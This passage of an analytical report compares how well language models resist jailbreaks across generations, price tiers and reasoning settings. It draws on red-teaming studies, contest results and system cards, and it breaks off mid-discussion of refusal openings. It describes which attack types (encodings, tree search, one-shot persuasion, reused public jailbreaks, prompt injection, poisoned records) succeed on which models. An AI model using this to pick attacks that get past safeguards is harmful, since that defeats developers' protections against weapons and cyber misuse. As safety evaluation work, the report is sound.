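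The gain looks smaller in the figures that 鲍 gives for the ChatGPT version. On severe biology requests, GPT-6 Sol was safe 98.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.4%. GPT-6 Sol's lead was therefore 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 in the September figures. OpenAI warns that it updates both its models and its tests, so its scores from different documents are not directly comparable.

An outside organisation, SecureBio, also tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards on biology requests. According to OpenAI, Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. OpenAI's own tests also showed an improvement, which was much larger in the fixed-prompt test. The two tests used different requests and different versions of the safeguards, so neither result can be used to correct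 the other. The safety gain from upgrading is probably closer to SecureBio's result than to a fall from 94% to 3%, at least for requests that no one has designed to beat the old model.

OpenAI's figures also show that progress was uneven before GPT-6. In the fixed-prompt test, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on severe violence, worse on high-risk biology and about the same on the other three subjects. On ordinary biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 Thinking, but it wrongly refused only 1.1% of harmless questions, down from 8.3%. The small loss of safety may have resulted from reducing over-refusal.

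OpenAI says GPT-5.6 brought so little change in trained refusal because, for that generation, it had concentrated on the system around the model, including classifiers that detect cyberabuse. It then put more work into the model itself for Astra. The earlier focus helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so much worse in tests without filters. In those tests, it gave unsafe help in response to more than 40% of the fixed prompts on every subject. The version sold to customers withstood every attack in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, and FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran those tests, found no universal jailbreak for it below an estimated cost of $14,000. An outside tester who compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's service might therefore have seen a clear improvement that had little to do with the model's weights.

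### Which attacks have faded

Simple disguises, such as encoding a request, now rarely work on Anthropic's models. Franco applied six fixed transformations to every request, making 46,956 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (a per-attempt ASR of 0.17%) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04%). Even if every success was on a different request, trying all six transformations broke only about 1% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Franco didn't repeat this test on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, so it is unclear whether it kept that protection.

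A fixed prompt that is more than a simple disguise, however, can keep working on newer models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for FAR.AI with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It succeeded every time without any changes and took them about 15 minutes of work.

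Struppek and colleagues also tried two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. None of the three attacks needed machine learning expertise, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. The test shows that DeepSeek released a new generation without fixing a vulnerability that was already public, but it can't show whether V4-Pro is better or worse than its predecessor overall, because the team did not give a success rate for V3.2. The team used DeepSeek's own service, so the result also reflects any filters running there.

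This failure was avoidable, because a developer can collect public jailbreaks and run them on a new model before release, as OpenAI does. For Astra, OpenAI retested old jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards and found no significant loss of protection. Skipping this step has worse consequences for a company that releases its model's weights. DeepSeek can protect its own service with a filter, but it can't fix copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded.

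Attacks that adapt to the model's replies have not faded in the same way, though in some cases they now take more skill or effort. Tree search succeeded on at least 5% of requests for all three models in Franco's study, and on roughly 10% to 12% of those that drew an answer. On both Fable models, about half of the successes came at the first step of the search. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and then added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which suggests that serious attacks on Astra have become harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute also saw the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rise from ten minutes to seven hours between two models.

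One-shot persuasion had almost stopped working on Fable 5, where it succeeded on 0.42% of requests, but it succeeded on 7.63% of requests to Fable 5.1. It takes the least effort of the attacks Franco ran on all three models, because it needs no feedback from the target, yet its success rate on Fable 5.1 was within about a percentage point of that of a full tree search. Even if the newer attacker model accounts for part of the rise, a customer who upgraded could not have relied on Fable 5's result. Franco therefore recommends testing each new version again, separately for each type of harm.

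## Whether larger tiers resist better than smaller ones

Among the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell, attacks usually succeed slightly less often on the higher tier of a generation than on the lower one. Among open-weight models, whose sizes are public, size is a poor predictor of robustness. A more capable model also gives better answers once jailbroken, so a top tier can have a lower attack success rate (ASR) and still give attackers more useful help.

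Larger models could plausibly resist jailbreaks better or worse than smaller ones. A more capable model may be better at spotting a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking request, and a company has the most reason to protect its most capable product. But a more capable model is also better at following complicated instructions, and many jailbreaks consist of them.

### Small gaps between tiers

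GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's top tier, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-6.2 Sol, the next tier down, on Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time on Astra and 2.3% on Sol. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 3.3%. These benchmarks use both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. Gray Swan tests new models as companies release them, collects attacks through public contests, and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

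The gap was much wider in OpenAI's fixed-prompt test of GPT-6 without filters, where 2.7% of high-risk biology attacks succeeded on Astra and 14.2% on Sol. Gray Swan tests a model's safeguards as a whole, so filters may be blocking many of the attacks that would succeed on Sol alone. OpenAI may also have improved Sol between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and the two tests used different attacks.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the best same-generation figures for Claude and Gemini in *JailBound*. They developed attacks on Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and then tried the same attacks on other models. In the Claude 4.5 generation, 24.2% of the attacks succeeded on Haiku, 20.8% on Sonnet and 17.5% on Opus, so the more expensive tiers resisted better. In Gemini 2.5, 39.2% succeeded on Flash, the cheaper tier, and 36.2% on Pro.

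Whether such gaps could be due to chance depends on the number of attempts. If a tester makes n independent attempts on each of two models and observes rates r₁ and r₂, the gap exceeds its 95% margin of error when

n > 1.96² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

| Pair, higher tier first | ASR per attempt | Attempts needed on each model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Sol, biology, no filters | 2.7% and 14.2% | about 45 |
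| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, chemical | 1.4% and 2.3% | about 1,700 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, biological | 2.9% and 3.3% | about 14,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 17.5% and 24.2% | about 280 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 17.5% and 20.8% | about 1,100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 36.2% and 39.2% | about 2,000 |

A small sample would be enough to establish the gap in OpenAI's own test, but none of the others. For GPT-6.2, a small lead for Astra on chemical weapons is plausible, but a buyer should treat the two models as equal on biological weapons. The Claude and Gemini gaps are harder to judge. Wu and colleagues had 26,554 attack prompts covering 169 combinations of harm, subject area and attack type. Testing with the full set would establish all of these gaps, but one prompt per combination would be too few for any of them. The models ranked in the same order under both of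 the study's methods for developing attacks, which makes a chance result less likely.

A model's refusals can also change from one day to the next. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' scores stayed flat over a month, but the share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. If refusals of harmful requests can shift in the same way, a gap of less than a percentage point could disappear within weeks, even if it was measured over many attempts.

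Even a real gap between tiers may not be caused by size. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 among the models that Anthropic protects with its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check for dangerous content. It doesn't list Haiku 4.5, so some of Haiku's higher ASR could come from the missing filter. The filter probably doesn't explain all of it, because Wu and colleagues tested many kinds of harm, and it can't explain why Opus did better than Sonnet, since both models have it.

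Differences between companies and generations can be much larger than those between tiers. In Gray Swan's chemical benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was jailbroken more than twice as often as either GPT-6.2 model. In Wu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro, the top tier of a newer generation, had an ASR of 47.5%, which was worse than the previous generation's cheap tier. FAR.AI compared four companies' leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resisted the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. Jailbreaking Grok in its weakest subject cost $24.

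### A contest won by a lower tier

GPT-6.1 Terra, from the third of OpenAI's four tiers, had the lowest ASR in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest. Attempts on it succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the weakest of the 24 ranked models. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't avoid Terra or single it out because of its reputation. They also had good reason to try hard, since the relaunched contest programme offered $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn (2026) reported in October in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

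The contest's 4,508 participants sent about 5.7 million messages, or roughly 220,000 per model, so chance can't explain the gap between Terra's 0.3% and the contest average of 2.8%. But the result doesn't show that Terra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra may not have been included, because Gray Swan dates it to November 17, a day after the contest opened. Terra's 0.3% also isn't comparable with Astra's 1.4% in the chemical benchmark, because the contest counts every message as an attempt and lets attackers adapt as they go.

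The contest rates also depend on who was attacking. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model, and they averaged 133 successes each. At a uniform success rate of 2.8% per message, 94% of people who sent 100 messages would have succeeded at least once. Either most participants gave up early or a skilled minority produced most of the successes, and probably both. A model that happened to face fewer skilled attackers would look more robust than it is.

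Still, Terra's result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more expensive models are safer. OpenAI trains the lower tiers and decides how to protect them, so it can make one of them very hard to jailbreak.

### Size among open-weight models

Open-weight models allow a more direct test of size. Wu and colleagues tested dozens of them, once with attacks tailored to each model and once with attacks developed on Qwen2.5 14B. To tailor an attack, they used the model's weights to find changes to the prompt that would make an answer more likely and a refusal less likely. Both tests started from the same prompts, and the same judge model scored the replies. The ASRs below are averages across two search methods, and sizes are in billions of weights.

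| Family | Size | ASR, tailored attacks | ASR, reused attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1 | 17.8% | 33.1% |
| | 4 | 38.4% | 32.4% |
| | 9 | 52.8% | 43.9% |
| | 12 | 57.8% | 43.1% |
| | 27 | 29.8% | 38.6% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 7 | 46.8% | 64.8% |
| | 13 | 51.2% | 61.8% |
| | 33 | 55.8% | 58.7% |
| Yi (01.AI) | 6 | 57.8% | 56.3% |
| | 34 | 40.0% | 41.8% |

The number of weights alone did not predict which model in these families would resist best. Under tailored attacks, the 12B Gemma model was weaker than both the smaller and larger ones. A mid-sized model was also the weakest in two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the 14B in Qwen2.5 and the 9B in Qwen3.5. Larger Vicuna models were easier to break than smaller ones, while larger Yi models were harder to break.

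One explanation for the weakness of medium-sized models is that greater size helps a model both follow an attack and recognize its intent. A very small model may be unable to follow an elaborate attack, or may give an answer too poor for the judge to count as harmful. A medium-sized model can follow the attack but may not recognize its intent, and a large one can do both. Wu and colleagues suggest that capacity could affect both abilities, but they did not test this and warn against inferring a specific size threshold from the results. Safety training may also differ within a family, and so may the model version. Vicuna's 33B model is version 1.3, while its smaller ones are version 1.5.

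The results for reused attacks also call for caution. Under these attacks, Vicuna's order reversed, with the largest model becoming the hardest to break, and the differences within Gemma shrank. Reused attacks also beat tailored ones on several models. On OpenChat 3.6 8B, they succeeded 67.7% of the time, compared with 24.6% for attacks built for that model. The tailored search missed that model's worst weaknesses, and it may have missed more on some sizes of Gemma or Qwen than on others. The data are good evidence that robustness does not rise steadily with size, but weaker evidence that medium-sized models are generally the most fragile.

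### What a successful jailbreak is worth

An attacker who gets past a refusal does not necessarily get a good answer. A jailbreak may require the model to read a coded message or keep up a role while it works on the question, and the quality of the answer can suffer. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and calculate it as

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

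Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from people experienced in attacking deployed models, and 19 disguised the request in some kind of code. The team used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences as a stand-in for harmful requests. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

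Within the 4.5 generation, the study's larger models lost less of their performance when jailbroken. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, about 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and about 12% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%, but comparing it with Haiku 4.5 shows the effect of tier less clearly because the two models also differ in generation and reasoning effort. Haiku 4.5's average accuracy fell from 61.2% to 40.8%, and Opus 4.6's from 83.6% to 76.5%.

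Much of the difference comes from the ability to read coded requests. In the transcripts the team examined from three models, accuracy closely tracked success at decoding, and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without codes also reduced Haiku's accuracy considerably, but they reduced the more capable models' accuracy by less than 10%. Across all models, the loss was larger on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that mainly needed recall (12.0%).

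The tax gives smaller models a kind of protection unrelated to refusal. It may also make them look more robust than they are, since a judge that checks for useful harmful content will score a garbled answer as a failed attack.

### When the lower ASR does more harm

The two studies can be combined for the Claude 4.5 generation. Multiplying the ASR by the jailbroken model's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers an attacker would get from 100 attempts.

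| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR per attempt | 24.2% | 20.8% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy without a jailbreak | 61.2% | 70.2% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy when jailbroken | 40.8% | 57.3% | 68.4% |
| Correct answers per 100 attempts | 9.9 | 11.9 | 12.0 |

Attacks succeed on Haiku 38% more often than on Opus, but a jailbroken Opus answers correctly 68% more often than a jailbroken Haiku. The attacker therefore gets about a fifth more correct answers from Opus, even though Opus has the lowest ASR of the three. Opus would need an ASR below about 14.4% to give attackers fewer correct answers than Haiku does.

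This is only an illustration, because the ASRs and the accuracies come from different attacks. The result depends heavily on the attack. If a jailbreak did not reduce accuracy, 100 attempts would yield 14.8 correct answers from Haiku and 13.6 from Opus, and Haiku would again be the greater risk. Some existing attacks come close to this. Zhu and colleagues tested one that uses an automated search to find text that gets a request past Anthropic's filters. It evaded the filters 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's performance at maximum effort by only 2%.

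Tasks with several steps shift the advantage back towards Opus. Suppose an attacker needs five correct answers in a row from one jailbroken conversation, and each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. With the tax, 100 attempts would produce about 0.3 complete sets from Haiku and 2.6 from Opus. Without it, they would produce about 2.1 and 4.9. Opus is therefore more useful to this attacker either way, unless the attacker can catch and correct Haiku's mistakes.

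Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on real multi-step work than on single questions. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice questions. Part of this loss may be because the team had not fully optimised the adapted jailbreaks for long tasks. They tested only Opus 4.6, so we don't know whether a smaller tier would have lost even more.

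## What happens when reasoning is switched on

Switching reasoning on makes some models much harder to jailbreak and others easier. It roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but it raised the success rate in most published tests of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Most models released since late 2025 are more robust with reasoning on, probably because developers have changed how they train them.

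Testing the same model with reasoning on and off is the cleanest comparison, but it isn't perfect. Reasoning gives a company's filters more text to check, and it can make a harmful answer more detailed without making a refusal less likely.

### Grok 4.1 Fast in two settings

In its May 2026 study, Cisco tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, counting Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning as two models. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, or 30,090 in all, and Cisco also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. Per-attempt ASRs ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn test. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had the highest multi-turn rate.

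| Grok 4.1 Fast | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn ASR | 34.15% | 23.98% | −10.17 |
| Multi-turn ASR | 88.30% | 43.47% | −44.83 |

Chance can't explain the multi-turn result. Cisco ran an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, spread over about 97 conversations. Attacks within one conversation may not be independent, but even if each conversation is counted as a single observation, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points.

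Cisco says the two runs used the same model, test software and prompts. It sells AI security products but has no obvious stake in whether reasoning helps.

Reasoning reduced Grok's single-turn ASR by about 30% and its multi-turn ASR by about 51%. The multi-turn reduction may be larger because these attacks often approach their goal gradually, which gives a model that reasons before every reply several chances to detect the attack. Cisco did not test this explanation.

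Even with reasoning on, Grok had the third-highest multi-turn ASR in the study. Most of the other models had much less room to improve, and Cisco did not test any of them with reasoning both on and off. The result shows that reasoning can greatly help a fragile model, but a buyer shouldn't expect a 45-point gain from a model that already resists most attacks.

### One jailbreak on many models

In a 2026 experiment, an independent researcher tried one universal jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies. The jailbreak combined techniques that others had already published. The researcher inserted 179 harmful requests into it, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researcher ran the full set twice on most models, once with reasoning off (or as low as the company allowed) and once with it set to high.

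Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies from 0 to 1 using the StrongREJECT rubric. Only replies with the maximum score counted as successes. Each request got one attempt per setting, so the ASR per attempt equals the ASR per request.

Reasoning lowered the ASR of most models that the jailbreak worked on at all. The largest effect was on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose ASR fell from 99.4% to 23.5%. The ASR of its successor, Kimi K3, fell from 20% to zero in 179 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%. In at least 86% of K3's replies with reasoning on, the reasoning explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt.

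Reasoning affected Google's models differently depending on their generation. It made the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash more dangerous. Judging by the available summaries of their reasoning, both models accepted the request immediately and used the extra reasoning to work out a more detailed answer. Under the strict scoring, a model that refuses just as often but writes more specific answers would have a higher ASR. Reasoning helped Gemini 3 and 3.1, although both remained vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fully harmful answers to 26 of the 29 cyber requests without reasoning and to 19 with it.

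Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement came from broken replies rather than refusals. In about ten of its 179 replies with reasoning on, the model began a harmful answer and then lapsed into repeated or irrelevant text, which the judge scored as a failed attack. This happened only about twice with reasoning off. The difference accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of the improvement, and an attacker might reverse it by trying again.

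The attack and the judge were the same for both Gemini generations, so neither can explain why reasoning began to help, but a filter could. With reasoning off, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned blocked replies to 114 of the 179 jailbreak attempts. With reasoning on, it returned blocked replies to all 179, most likely because a filter reads the model's reasoning as well as the prompt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends screening a model's reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs. A filter is a less likely explanation for Gemini 3 and 3.1 because they returned few empty replies, though a filter can also send a short refusal that looks like the model's own.

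The experiment tested one jailbreak, run once on each request. Several Claude models, including Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, resisted it completely, so the experiment can't show how reasoning affects their resistance. It also found no benefit from reasoning in some earlier Grok models, so Cisco's result for Grok 4.1 Fast may not apply to the whole Grok line.

### Higher success rates in thinking mode

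Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing nine models with four published attacks. The harmful requests came from two standard sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. The per-request ASR was higher in thinking mode, the study's name for reasoning mode, for almost every combination of model, attack and request set. A reply counted as harmful only if all three judge models agreed.

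Only six of the nine comparisons switch thinking on and off in the same model. The six models are four sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's proprietary Qwen-Plus, and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash. Thinking raised the ASR in 41 of their 48 pairs of results, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in three. For one of the attacks, the Qwen3 rates on AdvBench and HarmBench match to within 0.1 percentage points at all four sizes, so the paper probably lists the same runs twice. Counting those runs once still leaves 37 rises in 44 pairs.

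The other three comparisons, all involving DeepSeek models, show much less about the effect of thinking. For example, Yang compared a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama 8B with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. One attack succeeded on 39.0% of AdvBench requests to the DeepSeek model and 0.2% of those to Meta's. The two models also differ in their weights and safety training, which could account for the gap.

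Yang's scoring may also have exaggerated the effect. The judge models' instructions include a sample reply with its reasoning attached, so the judges apparently saw the reasoning as well as the answer. If a model discussed how to commit a crime in its reasoning and then refused, a judge might still call the reply harmful, whereas with thinking off the judge would see only the answer.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* by scoring the final answer separately. They tested the same four sizes of Qwen3 on harmful requests from public benchmarks, with one reply per request and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Thinking still increased the share of unsafe answers at every size. The table compares their results with Yang's for an attack that uses automated search to write natural-sounding prompts.

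| Qwen3 size | Yang: search attack on AdvBench, thinking off → on | Latif and colleagues: unsafe answers, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82.9% → 97.1% | 47.1% → 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 91.9% → 98.1% | 31.7% → 40.8% |
| 4B | 49.2% → 70.8% | 16.4% → 18.9% |
| 8B | 22.9% → 40.2% | 18.3% → 20.0% |

For the 4B and 8B models, the increases in the last column are much smaller than the increases under attack. Latif and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the three smaller sizes. Because a model can reach its output limit while reasoning and never answer, they also checked whether missing answers had distorted the comparison. When they included only requests answered in both settings, the increases were almost the same, ranging from 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points.

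Other researchers have also found models less safe under attack with reasoning switched on. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3 8B was safe 75.6% of the time without thinking and 52.0% with it, and Huawei's Pangu 7B fell from 99.8% to 75.0%. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3 gave more harmful answers to 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts with thinking on.

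However, most of this evidence comes from one model family, Qwen3, which four groups of researchers tested. Their results are good evidence that thinking makes Qwen3 more vulnerable to attack, but much weaker evidence that it does the same to models in general, especially models from companies with different safety training.

### Plain requests to Qwen3

Even within Qwen3, thinking does not always increase risk. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the family on 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six subjects and three levels of severity. The paper does not describe using any jailbreak, so it measures ordinary refusal. An expert model graded each answer from 0 to 3 on how harmful it was and, separately, on how easily someone could act on it.

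Turning thinking on made the smallest Qwen3 model, 0.6B, riskier. It made the middle sizes safer, with less harmful answers and more refusals, but made the largest model, 235B, riskier. With thinking on, the 235B model's harm score was 20.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 4.3 for the 32B model. About 80% of its replies contained no explicit refusal, compared with the 32B model's 46%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "always-help" tendency, in which the most capable model finds a legitimate-sounding reason to answer.

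The 235B result doesn't establish that thinking becomes dangerous above a certain size. Only one model of that size was in the comparison, and Alibaba may have trained it differently from the others. It also uses only about 22 billion of its weights at a time. That design alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the safest Qwen3 model in the study, a 30B version, also uses only some of its weights at a time.

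The results for the middle sizes seem to conflict with those of Latif and colleagues, who found that unsafe answers rose by 2.5 percentage points at 4B and 1.7 at 8B. The two studies used different requests, and a different mix of requests could easily have reversed increases this small. Latif and colleagues also scored answers as safe or unsafe, while Gao and colleagues graded their severity.

### A little reasoning and a lot

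The most recent results on reasoning concern attacks that are not quite jailbreaks. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) gave models tasks in which some of the supplied records were poisoned to cause a wrong decision. When a fast version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna that skips reasoning was told to treat the records cautiously, the attacks still succeeded on 49 of 96 poisoned inputs (51%). With the same instruction, they succeeded on four (4%) against GPT-6 Luna at low reasoning effort.

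That improvement took only about 28 tokens of reasoning on average, roughly one sentence. The reasoning also raised the average response time from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds, a delay that matters to a company making millions of automated decisions. The fast version may differ from ordinary Luna in other ways, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

Raising reasoning effort from low to high seems to matter less. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else. The researchers trained another model to write the attacks.

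| GPT-5.6 Terra, reasoning effort | ASR per attempt | Success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

High reasoning effort prevented fewer than one in ten of the attacks that succeeded at low effort. On tasks involving GitHub, the attack success rate per attempt was slightly higher at high effort (31.4%) than at low (30.6%). The researchers did not retrain the attacker for each setting. An attacker trained against high effort might do better, so the small overall gain could be an overestimate.

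These two studies suggest that some reasoning protects a model much better than none, and that adding more brings small gains. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different models and attacks. If it holds, pro variants may gain little robustness from their extra computation.

Longer reasoning can accompany a worse outcome. When Kimi K2.5 complied with the universal jailbreak despite reasoning, it used about 2.5 times as many reasoning tokens as otherwise. Yang also found longer reasoning behind harmful answers than behind safe ones. The extra length may be a result of complying rather than a cause, since a model that complies has to plan an answer and one that refuses can stop.

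### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's published results don't allow the same comparison. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company's tests of harmful requests combine results with thinking on and off when users can choose between them. When thinking is always on, as in Fable 5.1, the company reports only results with thinking on.

A single figure that combines results with thinking on and off can hide a large difference between them. Suppose a model gives harmless replies to 98% of harmful requests with thinking on and 94% with it off. An equal mix of the two gives 96%, which hides the fact that the rate of harmful replies is three times as high with thinking off (6% versus 2%). A customer would need the separate figures to decide whether turning thinking off to save money is worth the risk.

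Fable 5.1 always has thinking on, but it scored lower than Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 on single-turn harmful requests. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) or production safeguards, it gave harmless replies to 94.67% of the requests, while the other three scored between 96% and 97%. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict, and many of the replies it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. The requests were not jailbreaks, so the test measured ordinary refusal.

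OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's greater robustness extends to longer interactions. Outside testers can't measure how much of that robustness depends on reasoning, because they can't turn reasoning off in Astra, but they could run the test on GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

### Why the results disagree

The table lists the main comparisons by when each model came out, which is often well before the study that tested it.

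| Model | Release | Attack | Effect of reasoning on attack success or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | Early 2025 | Four published jailbreaks | Higher in most tests |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | Early 2025 | WildJailbreak prompts | Higher |
| Qwen3, middle sizes | Early 2025 | Plain harmful requests | Mixed |
| Qwen3, 235B | Early 2025 | Plain harmful requests | Higher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | First half of 2025 | One universal jailbreak | No benefit, or higher |
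| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | Mid-2025 | Jailbreaks that had worked on open-weight models | Higher in most tests |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Late 2025 | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks | Lower, especially multi-turn |
| Gemini 3 and 3.1 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | The same universal jailbreak | Lower |
| Kimi K2.5 and K3 | 2026 | The same universal jailbreak | Much lower |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2026 | Prompt injection, low vs. high effort | Slightly lower |
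| GPT-6 Luna | 2026 | Poisoned records | Much lower |

The results divide surprisingly well by model release date. Reasoning mostly made models released before autumn 2025 easier to jailbreak and later ones harder. Publication date is a worse guide, since Latif and colleagues published in November 2026 but tested models from early 2025.

Many of the older models are also small and open-weight, while most of the newer ones are large and proprietary. Gemini 2.5 is the most informative of the older models because it is a proprietary product from a leading company. Reasoning still failed to protect it, so size and openness can't be the whole explanation.

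The effect of release date must come from something developers changed over this period, most plausibly safety training. Training a model to reason well about mathematics and code may teach it to treat every request as a problem to solve. If the developer also rewards the model for considering whether a request is safe, the same reasoning ability can help it refuse.

Yang's study offers some support for this explanation. Yang also tested the models when they were made to begin their reasoning by checking whether the request was safe. On Qwen3 8B, this cut the ASR of the search attack on AdvBench from 40.2% to zero, compared with 22.9% with thinking off. Yang found explicit safety checks in the Qwen3 models' reasoning in 69% of cases with this intervention and in none without it. The weights were the same throughout, so the content of the reasoning had a larger effect than whether thinking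 was on.

The intervention did not work on the smallest Qwen3 model, where the same attack still succeeded on 97.0% of AdvBench requests, almost exactly as before. A very small model may be unable to recognise a disguised request even when prompted to look for one. Because the test adds text to the prompt instead of changing the training, it shows only that safer reasoning can produce safer answers, not that Google or xAI achieved their gains this way.

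Attack type explains some of the remaining disagreement. For the middle sizes of Qwen3, thinking reduced the harm from plain requests in Gao and colleagues' test but made jailbreaks more successful in other tests. Brief reasoning may be enough for a model to notice that a plain request is openly harmful, but a jailbreak supplies a false justification that the model may adopt as it reasons.

*JevBreak* (2026) shows the same kind of split in attacks on automated decisions. As reasoning increased, successful attacks that relied on a bare command fell from 105 to 17, but the success rate of attacks that planted a forged result rose from 36.1% to 44.8%. Reasoning apparently made the model less willing to obey an unexplained order but more willing to rely on false evidence. Whether reasoning appeared to make the system safer therefore depended on which type of attack was tested.

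## How reasoning can strengthen or undo a refusal

By reasoning before answering, a model can work out what the user is requesting and check it against a safety policy. The same reasoning can also produce a justification for complying. Most of what researchers know about these effects comes from small open-weight models, whose reasoning and internal states anyone can inspect, so it may not hold for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

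### A refusal without reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the request and everything it has written so far. Without reasoning, the model has to begin its reply before it has written anything about whether to comply. The most likely continuation is one that fits the opening, so a reply that starts with "I cannot" will probably become a refusal, and one that starts like a helpful answer will probably continue as one.

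Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that those first words alone can produce most of the effect of safety training. They sent 330 harmful requests to small models from Meta and Google. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The team then made the base versions of Llama and Google's Gemma, which have no safety training, open every reply with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma.

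If we ignore the rare replies that open with a refusal and then comply anyway, the risk has two parts:

chance of a harmful reply = chance of a non-refusing opening × chance of harmful content after such an opening

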